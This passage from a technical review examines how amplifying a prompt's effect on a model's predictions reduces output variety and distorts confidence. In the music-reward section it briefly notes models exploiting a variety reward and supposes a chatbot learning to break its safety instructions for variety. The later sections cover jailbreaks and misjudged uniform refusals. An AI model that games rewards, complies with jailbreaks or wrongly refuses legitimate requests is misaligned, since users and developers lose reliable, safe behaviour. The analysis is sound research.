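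Researchers compare several answers to one prompt by wording or by meaning. Self-BLEU, which Buzzard used for paraphrases, measures how much the wording overlaps. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different sequences of one to five words and corrects for length. To compare meaning, researchers use a separate model to convert each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and average the similarity over all pairs of vectors. The Vendi Score converts the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, sixteen unrelated answers score 16, and fifteen identical answers with one unrelated answer score about 1.3.

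Researchers can apply the same measures across prompts by pooling the answers. If they also have a collection of human texts, they can measure recall, roughly the share of human texts that have a close match among the generated ones. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used recall in *Mind the Gap* to compare machine-written stories with 2,650 human ones.

### Fewer likely tokens and fewer solvable problems

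In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues measured next-token entropy in Falcon-7B, a base model, on about 33,000 prompts. Amplification lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. If they used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to choosing among about 110 equally likely tokens instead of 220. Amplification also changed the ranking of the most likely tokens somewhat, which lowering the temperature cannot do. After the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", it favoured words about dragons and Paris and suppressed dates and the names of other places, such as "1913" and "Queensland".

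The programming results come closer to measuring variety among answers. HumanEval contains 164 Python problems with automatic tests. Its score, pass@k, is the percentage of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts passes, so pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@100 also counts problems the model rarely solves.

When outputs become less varied, pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Its expected pass@1 is 25.5%, and its expected pass@100 is about 82%, because it has a 63% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 100 attempts. If amplification raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@100 falls to 50%.

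The table gives the results for CodeGen-350M, a small model trained on Python, at three temperatures.

| γ | pass@1 (%), temperature 0.2 | pass@100 | pass@1, temperature 0.6 | pass@100 | pass@1, temperature 0.8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 7.2 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 26.1 |
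| 1.75 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 23.7 | 7.7 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 |

At a temperature of 0.2, pass@1 rose slightly at γ = 1.1 while pass@100 fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, a loss of only about three problems, which could be chance. At γ = 2, pass@100 was down to 17.6%, but pass@1 had fallen too, so some of that loss reflects worse code. The best evidence of lost variety is at a temperature of 0.8, where γ = 2 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@100 by about 13 percentage points. At 0.6, however, pass@100 did not fall until γ = 2.

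Sanchez and colleagues also found many problems that the model occasionally solved without amplification and never solved with it. Some of these would have gone unsolved in a second run without amplification, because rare successes vary by chance. The overall fall in pass@100 is therefore stronger evidence than the list of problems the model stopped solving.

### Repeated samples from a music model

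Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, measured variety among whole outputs. They amplified the text prompt in the logits of a version of Google's MusicLM, which writes music one token at a time, as a language model writes text. They scored variety as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of two clips made from the same prompt. Variety fell from 0.5 at γ = 1 to about 0.37 at γ = 3, where quality was best, and to 0.3 at γ = 7.

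Listeners also found the ordinary model's clips more varied than the amplified model's. For 50 prompts, three raters each compared a pair of clips from each model, and they judged the ordinary pair more varied 78% of the time, counting ties as half. For a plain prompt such as "Rock song.", the amplified model tended to produce very similar-sounding guitars. In a separate test of quality, the amplified model won 68% of the time.

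This model doesn't use diffusion, so the mode collapse of guided image models cannot depend entirely on removing noise. The result fits the prediction that reweighting tokens is enough to make repeated answers alike.

### Training variety back in

Cideron and colleagues then tried to keep the quality of amplification without the loss of variety. They trained the model to reproduce its own amplified predictions at γ = 3, which removed the need for a second pass. The trained model's outputs also became less varied, with variety falling to about 0.37 within a thousand training steps. In another version, they also added a reward for generating two different clips from the same prompt. Finally, they averaged the weights of the two trained models.

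The table compares each version with the ordinary model, according to the human raters. A score of 50% means a draw.

| Version | Better quality (%) | More varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified at γ = 3 | 68 | 22 |
| Trained to imitate amplification | 66 | 19 |
| Trained with the variety reward as well | 58 | 50 |
| Average of the two trained models | 72 | 28 |

The variety reward brought variety back to the ordinary model's level and kept some of the gain in quality. The averaged model matched the amplified model in quality and was rated more varied in 57% of direct comparisons, but with only 150 ratings, that difference could be due to chance.

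Models can also exploit such rewards. The rewarded model scored as more varied than the ordinary one on the embedding measure, but listeners heard no difference, and some of its clips had excessive background drums. The rewarded model's entropy per token stayed as low as the amplified model's, which confirms that entropy doesn't always reflect variety that people notice. *DRAGON* (2025) reports a similar problem in a music diffusion model. Training on the Vendi Score alone raised the score by 41% but distorted the music, and adding a reward for pleasing sound fixed this.

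As Cideron and colleagues increased the variety reward, the music matched its text prompts less closely, while its predicted appeal to listeners hardly changed. A chatbot trained this way could learn to vary its answers by sometimes breaking its safety instructions, so a developer would have to reward variety only among answers that follow them.

### Chatbots' answers are already alike

Amplification would usually be applied to a model that has already lost variety in training. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models gave an identical motto for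 a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same similarity within 15 newer models but disputed what it means. Answers to one prompt share a subject and a format, so they score highly for similarity even if their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity, and some repetition remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of that repetition is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the models' metaphors for time used a river, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity.

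Comparing a model before and after chat training avoids some of these problems. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The average distance in meaning fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model and 0.11 in the finished chat model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, the reasoning model's answers became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Their distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while their EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

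Some of this loss of variety is welcome because it removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on IFEval, where correct answers are those that follow the instruction.

It isn't clear whether amplification would add much to this narrowing, because a model that already gives nearly the same answer every time has little variety left to lose. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that moving a chat model's predictions back towards its base model's during decoding can restore variety, usually without lowering quality. This is roughly the reverse of amplifying what chat training changed. They also found that putting a story request into chat format usually made the stories more alike. If only the instructed prompt uses that format, amplification could strengthen the format's effect along with the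 instruction's, which is another reason to use the same format for both prompts.

### Amplifying an instruction to be different

Amplifying an instruction that makes common answers less likely should increase variety. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's metaphors for time compare it to a river, and an instruction to avoid clichés lowers this to 60%. If all the other metaphors gain in proportion, amplifying the instruction at γ = 2 lowers the river's share to 36%. If an instruction to use familiar images instead raised the share from 80% to 90%, the same amplification would raise it further, to 95%.

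In *G2*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a related contrast between two prompts. Both showed a model its own earlier answers, but one asked for something different and the other for something similar. They added a multiple of the difference between the two resulting predictions to the model's ordinary logits wherever entropy was at least 0.1. This method combines three predictions, so its strength does not convert to γ. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on requests with many good answers. A separate model scored quality, and the count is the number of distinct answers out of ten.

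| Method | Distinct answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Temperature of 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Prompt asking for different answers | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Contrast between the two prompts | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The contrast added nearly two distinct answers with little loss of quality. The prompt alone added more, but it made the answers much worse. The method works partly because the model's input includes what it has already written, which an ordinary system prompt leaves out.

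Changing the persona can also add variety without any amplification. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet with startling imagery, the embeddings of each model's answers spread over more dimensions, from an effective 17 to 29. The effective number of distinct ideas rose less, from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

### Variety within one prompt and across many

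Amplification can make answers to the same request more alike and answers to different requests less alike. Suppose a model answers each of several requests half the time with the same generic reply and half the time with one specific to the request. Without the request, it would give the generic reply 60% of the time and each specific one 4% of the time. Amplifying the request at γ = 2 raises the specific reply to 94%. Two answers to the same request then match 88% of the time, up from 50%, while answers to two different requests match only 0.4% of the time, down from 25%. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, makes this argument when it says that guidance increases variety by suppressing generic responses. The argument is compatible with Buzzard's finding that guidance made paraphrases of the same question more alike.

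The argument works for amplified user requests, but a system prompt is the same for every request. Amplifying it moves all the answers in the same direction, so an assistant's answers may become more alike while differing more from those of other assistants. Dong and colleagues' essays, for example, became simpler for the 18-year-old as well as for the child. Cideron and colleagues found a similar effect when they used "Bad audio quality." as the reference for every piece of music. Compared with a blank reference, this doubled the gain in predicted appeal, but the music matched its individual prompts less well than it did without amplification.

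Outputs could still vary more from prompt to prompt if a developer amplifies a different persona for each user. But different prompts don't guarantee different outputs. *MADlibs* (2026) compared five ways of generating prompts for music models and found that the instruments and keys in the music depended mainly on the model, however varied the prompts were.

### When a safety instruction should produce uniform answers

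When a safety instruction forbids a request, the developer wants the same decision every time. The mechanism that lowers pass@100 can then help by removing the rare harmful answers that an attacker might otherwise get by trying repeatedly.

Uniform refusals are harmful when the model has misjudged a legitimate request, because trying again is less likely to help. If the model refuses a request half the time, the user has a 97% chance of getting an answer within five attempts. If amplification raises the refusal rate to 95%, that chance falls to 23%.

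Variety also matters among the answers that the instruction permits. Someone asking for story ideas or views on a disputed question may need several different answers, as may a program that samples many solutions and keeps the best. A safety instruction need not make these answers more alike, but amplifying its tone and stock phrases could. Average variety over all answers can't isolate this effect, because it also falls when refusals become more consistent. Developers can separate the two effects by counting refusals and then measuring variety only among permitted answers, much as Karouzos and colleagues did with correct answers.

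## Does amplification distort a model's confidence?

Some applications use a model's confidence to decide which answers to trust, for example by sending every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer. Amplification changes the probabilities this confidence is based on, so it can make a model look overconfident or underconfident. No published study appears to have measured this effect for an amplified safety instruction, so the evidence comes from related methods.

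### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 answers with 60% confidence. If 45 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 points. If 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 60% and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

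A low ECE does not by itself make confidence useful. The model in this example is right 69% of the time. If it reported 69% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, often with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

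A program can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens, asking the model to state a percentage, or drawing several answers and counting how many agree. These methods can give very different results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated percentages, after a temperature correction, were generally better calibrated than token probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, often with less than half the expected calibration error.

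Some papers use "calibration" for a different procedure, which removes a model's bias towards certain labels. It subtracts an estimate of that bias from the logits, much as amplification subtracts a reference. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) points out that this procedure aims to improve accuracy rather than calibration in the usual sense.

### How amplification shifts a yes-or-no answer

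Suppose a well-calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when prompted with an instruction. The effect of amplification depends on the probability it gives "yes" under the reference prompt.

| "Yes" under the reference prompt | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

When the reference probability of "yes" is 0.50, amplification makes the model overconfident. At γ = 2, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would pass the operator's 90% threshold and skip review. When the reference probability is 0.90, the instruction slightly lowers the probability of "yes", and amplification exaggerates the drop, making the model underconfident at γ = 2. At γ = 3, "no" becomes more likely than "yes", although the instructed model gave "yes" a probability of 80%.

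These conclusions assume that the reference prediction adds no information about the right answer. Calibration guarantees 80% accuracy only on average over all the questions where the instructed model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. If "yes" were right 94% of the time when the reference probability was 0.50 and 64% of the time when it was 0.90, the amplified probabilities at γ = 2 would be more accurate than the instructed model's. There is no general reason to expect this, because amplification counts the evidence from one instruction more than once.

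Developers often correct overconfidence by choosing a temperature that fits labelled examples, a method called temperature scaling. One temperature cannot correct both kinds of error. At γ = 2, a temperature of 2 brings 0.94 back to 0.80 but moves 0.64 to 0.57, further from the correct value. At γ = 3, no temperature can restore "yes" as the preferred answer when the reference is 0.90, because temperature never changes the order of the options.

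Similar reversals happen in practice. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested context-aware decoding, which amplifies the effect of a passage, on questions where the passage agreed with what the models already knew. Averaged over six models, the method turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones. Asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from the correct 111 to "two". Resampling without amplification also turns some correct answers wrong, but fewer. The losses were larger where the model was already likely to give the same answer without the passage, as in the bottom row of the table.

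Confidence stated in words can shift too, because amplification also affects which percentage the model states. Suppose a model states either 90% or 60%, and an instruction to be cautious lowers the chance of "90%" from 0.7 to 0.5. The instruction alone lowers the average stated confidence from 81% to 75%, and amplifying it at γ = 2 lowers the average to 69%, even if the answers are just as accurate as before.

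Agreement among samples is no more reliable as a measure of confidence than the amplified probabilities. For a one-word answer, the share of samples that agree estimates the amplified probability. For longer answers, amplification tends to make repeated samples more alike, so agreement could rise without any gain in accuracy.

### Measured shifts in models that read images

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how contrast at γ = 2 shifts yes-or-no answers. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a 2023 model that takes images and text, 9,000 questions about whether an object appeared in a picture. They then compared its wrong "yes" answers with its right ones.

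Shifts are measured in log-odds, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. The median answer was 3.16 from the boundary between "yes" and "no", or 96% confidence. The table shows where the average shift would move an answer that started at 96% confidence.

| Reference | Average shift, wrong answers | Average shift, right answers | New confidence, wrong answers (%) | New confidence, right answers (%) |
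|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of the image | +3.32 | +3.60 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Only the least useful parts of the image | +1.61 | +3.11 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Misleading instruction | −0.17 | −0.06 | 95.2 | 95.7 |

With the noisy image as the reference, the model became more confident in 96.5% of its wrong answers, and the average increase was nearly as large as for its right answers. With the misleading instruction, the closest of the three references to instruction amplification, confidence hardly changed. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the direction of the shift depends on how the reference is built, not on whether the object is present.

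Adding the same constant to the log-odds of every question raised accuracy from 85.5% with ordinary greedy decoding to 86.9%, which was higher than all three contrastive methods. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) also found that telling a model to choose "yes" whenever possible brought gains similar to those from contrastive decoding. Better accuracy on yes-or-no questions may therefore come from a general bias towards one answer, which can make the model's confidence less accurate. Neither result shows how large the ECE would be, and a safety instruction might shift answers more than the misleading instruction did.

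### Contrastive search is not contrastive decoding

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine decoding methods and found that contrastive search gave the best uncertainty estimates on average. This method penalises tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens, which reduces repetition. Despite its name, it does not subtract one prediction from another, so its good result is not evidence in favour of amplification.

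The study also tested true contrastive decoding, with a small model as the reference. Instead of ECE, it measured how well uncertainty identifies poor outputs. A score of 100 means discarding the least certain outputs removes the worst ones first, and a negative score means better outputs tended to look less certain. The table averages the scores over question answering, translation, programming and, for all but the largest model, summarising. It uses the probability of the whole output as the measure of confidence. The Llama 2 averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the printed averages do not match them.

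| Model | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 24.6 | 24.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 23.6 | 24.0 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.9 | 27.3 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.7 | 3.7 |

Contrastive decoding did little harm to confidence on Llama 2 but made it almost useless or misleading on the other three models. When Hashimoto and colleagues used average token entropy as the measure instead, contrastive decoding did better than greedy decoding on Llama 2 (30.5 to 18.9) but still did worse on the others.

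These results probably exaggerate the harm from mild instruction amplification. The study's formula shrinks the logits as it subtracts, which flattens the probabilities as a higher temperature would. For some tasks, the chosen setting gave the small model's subtracted logits at least as much weight as the large model's logits, which no finite γ would do. A small model is also a cruder reference than the large model itself with a different prompt.

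Contrastive methods made models look less certain in some cases and more certain in others. On trivia questions, contrastive decoding raised Llama 2's average token entropy from 0.13 to 0.25, while DoLa, which contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one, lowered it to 0.05. Hashimoto and colleagues describe DoLa's probabilities as overconfident. Sanchez and colleagues found that amplifying a prompt also lowered entropy.

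### Chat models are overconfident before amplification

The yes-or-no example started from a calibrated model, but most chat models are not calibrated. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their chat versions on MMLU-Pro. Chat training raised ECE in all seven. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On the GPQA science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

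*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration to preference training, which teaches models to favour certain responses too strongly, and this carries over to multiple-choice questions. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) first found mixed results, but under stricter conditions they found that chat training consistently harmed calibration.

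Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles amplification. They took the difference between the weights of Gemma-3-12B's base and chat versions, multiplied it by λ, and added it to the base model. At λ = 1 this gives the chat model, and a λ above 1 exaggerates everything that chat training changed.

| λ | BBH accuracy (%) | BBH ECE | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 54.3 | 0.022 | 19.4 |
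| 1 (chat model) | 63.3 | 0.325 | 77.1 |
| 1.1 | 62.8 | 0.339 | 75.4 |
| 1.5 | 57.2 | 0.401 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 0.612 | 10.4 |

ECE nearly doubled between λ = 1 and λ = 2, mainly because accuracy fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence stayed between 93% and 98% at every λ from 1 to 2, even though the number of correct answers halved. Changing weights affects every calculation inside the model, so instruction amplification may not follow the same curve. But if strong amplification harms reasoning, as it did in Dong and colleagues' mathematics tests, confidence may not fall enough to signal the problem.

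Moving the weights the other way improved calibration but made the model less safe. A blend with 90% of the chat model's weights lowered BBH ECE to 0.26 and followed instructions almost as well, but its score on ToxiGen, a test of whether models avoid toxic text, fell from 86 to 58.

### Using the contrast as a measure of confidence

The difference between two predictions can also help estimate confidence without changing the answer. In *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025) drew ten answers to a question with a passage and ten without it, grouped them by meaning, and calculated how much the passage lowered the entropy across these groups. A large drop suggests the model's answer comes from the passage.

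A small drop may mean that the model already knew the answer or that it failed to understand the passage. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured agreement across all twenty answers and trained a small network to combine the two scores. With Llama-3-8B, adding agreement raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89 on a set of conversational questions and from 0.76 to 0.96 on a set of educational ones. Amplification has no second check, so it can work against an answer that the model already knew.

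### Reading confidence from the ordinary prediction

The simplest remedy is to choose tokens with amplification but report their unamplified probabilities. This takes no extra computation, because the program already has the instructed logits at every step. In the yes-or-no example, the reported confidence in "yes" stays at 0.80 when the reference is 0.50. When the reference is 0.90 and γ = 3, the decoder picks "no", but the program reports a confidence of only 0.20, which would send the answer to the reviewer.

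The model's ordinary prediction is a less reliable measure of confidence for longer answers, because it depends on text that the amplified decoder has already chosen. Suppose a model takes a sound approach to a problem 80% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. Each approach leads to its own answer 95% of the time and to the other's answer 5% of the time. Under ordinary decoding, the flawed approach's answer appears 23% of the time. But if amplification leads the model into the flawed approach, the ordinary prediction at the last step gives that answer a probability of 95%.

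Sampling several complete answers without amplification would reveal the problem, since only about 23% of them would agree with the amplified one. But sampling repeatedly multiplies the computation required, and Hu and colleagues warn that an overconfident model may repeat the same wrong answer.

The ordinary probabilities of a chat model also need correcting. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) recommend grouping sampled answers by meaning and recalibrating the resulting probabilities on labelled examples before choosing an answer. They stress that calibration holds on average and does not show whether a particular answer is right. An ordinary model that is well calibrated overall could therefore still be poorly calibrated on the questions where amplification changes the answer.

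Lee and colleagues used passages altered to contradict what the models remembered, and looked for answers that came from memory instead of the passage. Flagging the answers with the lowest ordinary probability caught just over half of these errors. Flagging the same number of answers by checking whether they appeared in the passage caught 99.5%.

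## Which changes to the method lower the costs?

Developers can change when the decoder amplifies, which part of the difference it amplifies, what it uses as the reference, or how strongly it amplifies. Image researchers have tested the first three kinds of change, and each has a rough counterpart in text. Changes to the strength come from work on documents that contradict a model's memory. Tests of opposite reference prompts and of choosing a direction for each request measured refusals. Most of the other methods come from studies that did not amplify a safety instruction, so we can only infer how they would affect safety instructions.

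### Amplifying only at some steps

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance does most of its harm early, when an image is mostly noise, by steering the samples for a prompt towards a handful of similar layouts. In the middle of the process it makes details crisper, and near the end it has little effect. They therefore applied guidance only at a middle range of noise levels.

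Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got the best result on their largest ImageNet model by guiding only 6 of the 32 steps, which lowered FID from 1.81 to 1.40. This setting also allowed stronger guidance, with γ = 2 instead of 1.2. Recall rose while precision hardly changed, so the method mainly restored variety. In Stable Diffusion XL, the colours also looked less garish. When they switched guidance on or off at one step at a time, they consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over several steps.

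Ordinary language models have no noise levels, so a decoder has to use position or uncertainty to determine when to amplify the instruction. Position works for refusals, where Qi and colleagues adjusted only the first ten tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that guidance in masked diffusion models was also most useful near the start. They measured whether a text met its requirement, not how much the texts varied, so the apparent conflict with the image result may not be real. The early steps settle the overall plan of an output, so guidance there could both enforce a requirement and remove alternatives.

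Yang and colleagues amplified wherever entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, exceeded a fixed threshold. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving threshold, amplifying only where the model's confidence is unusually low compared with its confidence in recent predictions. To compute the reference prediction, the method gives the model its own solution with the most confident tokens replaced by placeholders. The contrast therefore favours tokens that the full solution supports.

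The table averages accuracy over four mathematics competitions, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Model | Ordinary decoding (%) | Yang and colleagues' method (%) | Tang and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Both methods improved reasoning on all three models and performed similarly on the two larger ones. Tang and colleagues chose their thresholds using one of the four competitions, so the scores on that competition are probably slightly inflated. One of the four settings they tried gave the 8B model no gain there, although they write that every setting did better than ordinary decoding.

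The gap in average confidence between right and wrong solutions also widened, from 3.6 to 4.3 on the paper's scale, so amplifying at uncertain tokens doesn't have to make confidence less informative. However, the method needs a second cache as large as the first, and filling it takes computation even where the program amplifies nothing.

*SPREG* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) amplifies only when entropy rises suddenly, to at least 2.0 (equivalent to about seven equally likely options) and far above its average over the last ten tokens. It amplifies for one to three tokens, then pauses for 30 to avoid overcorrecting. The reference is a prediction from a neutral prompt, and the base strength is γ = 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the stage of the solution.

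On Qwen3-8B, the number of AIME 2025 problems solved rose from 17 to 23 out of 30. Over all seven benchmarks, it rose only from 939 to 948 out of 1,744, and outside the two AIME competitions the net gain was one problem. The AIME 2025 baseline of 57% may have been low by chance, since Tang and colleagues measured 68% for the same model over eight attempts per problem, though their decoding settings may have differed. The program also lowers the temperature and penalises repetition when entropy stays high for a long time, so amplification may not account for the whole gain.

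Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct mistakes the model makes confidently, because entropy is low in those cases. They add that sharpening uncertain predictions may remove variety that could have produced a right answer by chance.

Confident mistakes are a serious problem for safety. Suppose a jailbreak leaves a model 99% likely to comply without the safety instruction and 95% likely with it. The entropy of the instructed prediction is about 0.2, which is too low to trigger amplification under either Yang and colleagues' usual threshold of 0.5 or the minimum of 2.0 in *SPREG*, so the model would refuse only 5% of the time. Amplifying at γ = 3 would raise refusals to 59%, unless a plausibility threshold of one tenth ruled out refusal first.

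### Amplifying only part of the difference

Adaptive projected guidance, the method that Sadat and colleagues developed against oversaturation, changes the update instead of its timing. It gives less weight to the part of the difference that acts like a contrast control, the part parallel to the predicted image:

guided prediction = prompted prediction + (γ − 1) × (perpendicular part + η × parallel part)

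Here η is below one. The method also limits the length of each update.

This change also restored some variety. On a small ImageNet model at γ = 4, recall, a measure of variety, rose from 0.48 to 0.62, while precision stayed at 0.85. Recall was 0.56 without the limit on length and 0.60 without the projection, so the limit did more for variety. On Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, average saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but recall rose only from 0.49 to 0.50. The extra calculation takes less than half a millisecond per step, compared with about 130 milliseconds for the network.

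The same split means something different for logits. Adding a multiple of the instructed logits to themselves scales them all by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does. Removing the parallel part would therefore remove this sharpening and keep the changes in the tokens' relative standing. But it could also remove the intended effect. If the vocabulary were only "Sure" and "Sorry", with logits centred on zero, the whole difference would be parallel, and removing it would cancel the amplification.

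The plausibility threshold works differently, because it excludes unlikely tokens but leaves the exaggerated differences among the rest unchanged. It is more like clipping pixel values to their valid range, which left the colours too strong. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, strong contrast likewise harmed reasoning even with a threshold.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, give examples of what a threshold might and might not prevent. They used a formula with no threshold to amplify a passage's effect on the model's answers to factual questions. The share of answers that matched the expected wording fell sharply, even when the passage agreed with what the model already knew.

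| Model | γ = 0.75 (%) | γ = 2 (%) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 21 | Answers correctly, then copies out the passage |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 36 | Stops too soon, as in "Greenland" for "Greenland shark" |
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 25 | Writes rows of underscores or scraps of website text |

A threshold should prevent most of Mistral's failures, because they consist of tokens that were very unlikely before amplification. It would probably do less for the other two models, because their failures come from continuing or stopping at the wrong moment, and both choices can be plausible.

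A cap on how far amplification can raise each token would be the counterpart to the limit on length. In the three-token safety example, suppose each unit of strength above one could multiply a token's weight by at most 2.7. At γ = 3, the junk token would then have a probability of 4% instead of 98%, and "Sorry" would have 78%. Unlike a threshold, a cap would not exclude a refusal that starts out unlikely, though it would limit how quickly its probability could rise as strength increases. The example is invented, and a real vocabulary has many junk tokens whose small probabilities could still add up.

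*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* uses projection inside a text model. Each layer has several attention heads, units that gather information from other tokens. The method takes the output of heads that draw on distant tokens, removes the part that resembles the output of short-range heads, and amplifies the rest. It needs only one pass per step. On LLaDA-8B, it raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 46.7% to 48.4% and the score on a test of long texts from 26.2 to 29.5. On Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary language model, the gains were small and uneven. The method strengthens the influence of distant text in general, so it would help a safety instruction only where distance weakens the instruction's effect.

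### Changing the reference

Guidance in image models moves samples towards the prompt and away from the output of a worse model, and these two effects are hard to separate. The unprompted network is worse because it has to cover every kind of image and usually receives only a small share of the training. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model had an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them.

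Their method, autoguidance, keeps only the second effect. Its reference is a smaller, less trained version of the same model, given the same prompt. Both versions tend to make errors in the same places, but the weaker one's are larger, so the difference between them points towards better images. Because both versions get the same prompt, autoguidance does not push samples towards the prompt's most typical examples.

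The table gives FID on ImageNet for the smallest and largest models they tested, each at its best guidance strength.

| Method | Small model | Best γ | Large model | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1 | 1.91 | 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.81 | 1.2 |
| Guidance in a limited interval | 1.68 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 2.05 |

Autoguidance did best on both models. With a text-to-image model, it also preserved the style and layout of pictures that classifier-free guidance simplified. Training the weaker version added 3.6% to the training compute of the small model and about 11% to that of the large one.

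The weaker model has to have the same kind of flaws as the main model. In one experiment, Karras and colleagues damaged a good model slightly and used a more heavily damaged copy as the weaker model. Guidance restored the original FID almost exactly when both had the same kind of damage, such as randomly disabled units (dropout), but did not help at all when one had dropout and the other had noisy input. Artificial damage also failed to produce a useful weaker model for guiding an undamaged one. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes switching on dropout in the main model to create the weaker version, which would avoid training a second model.

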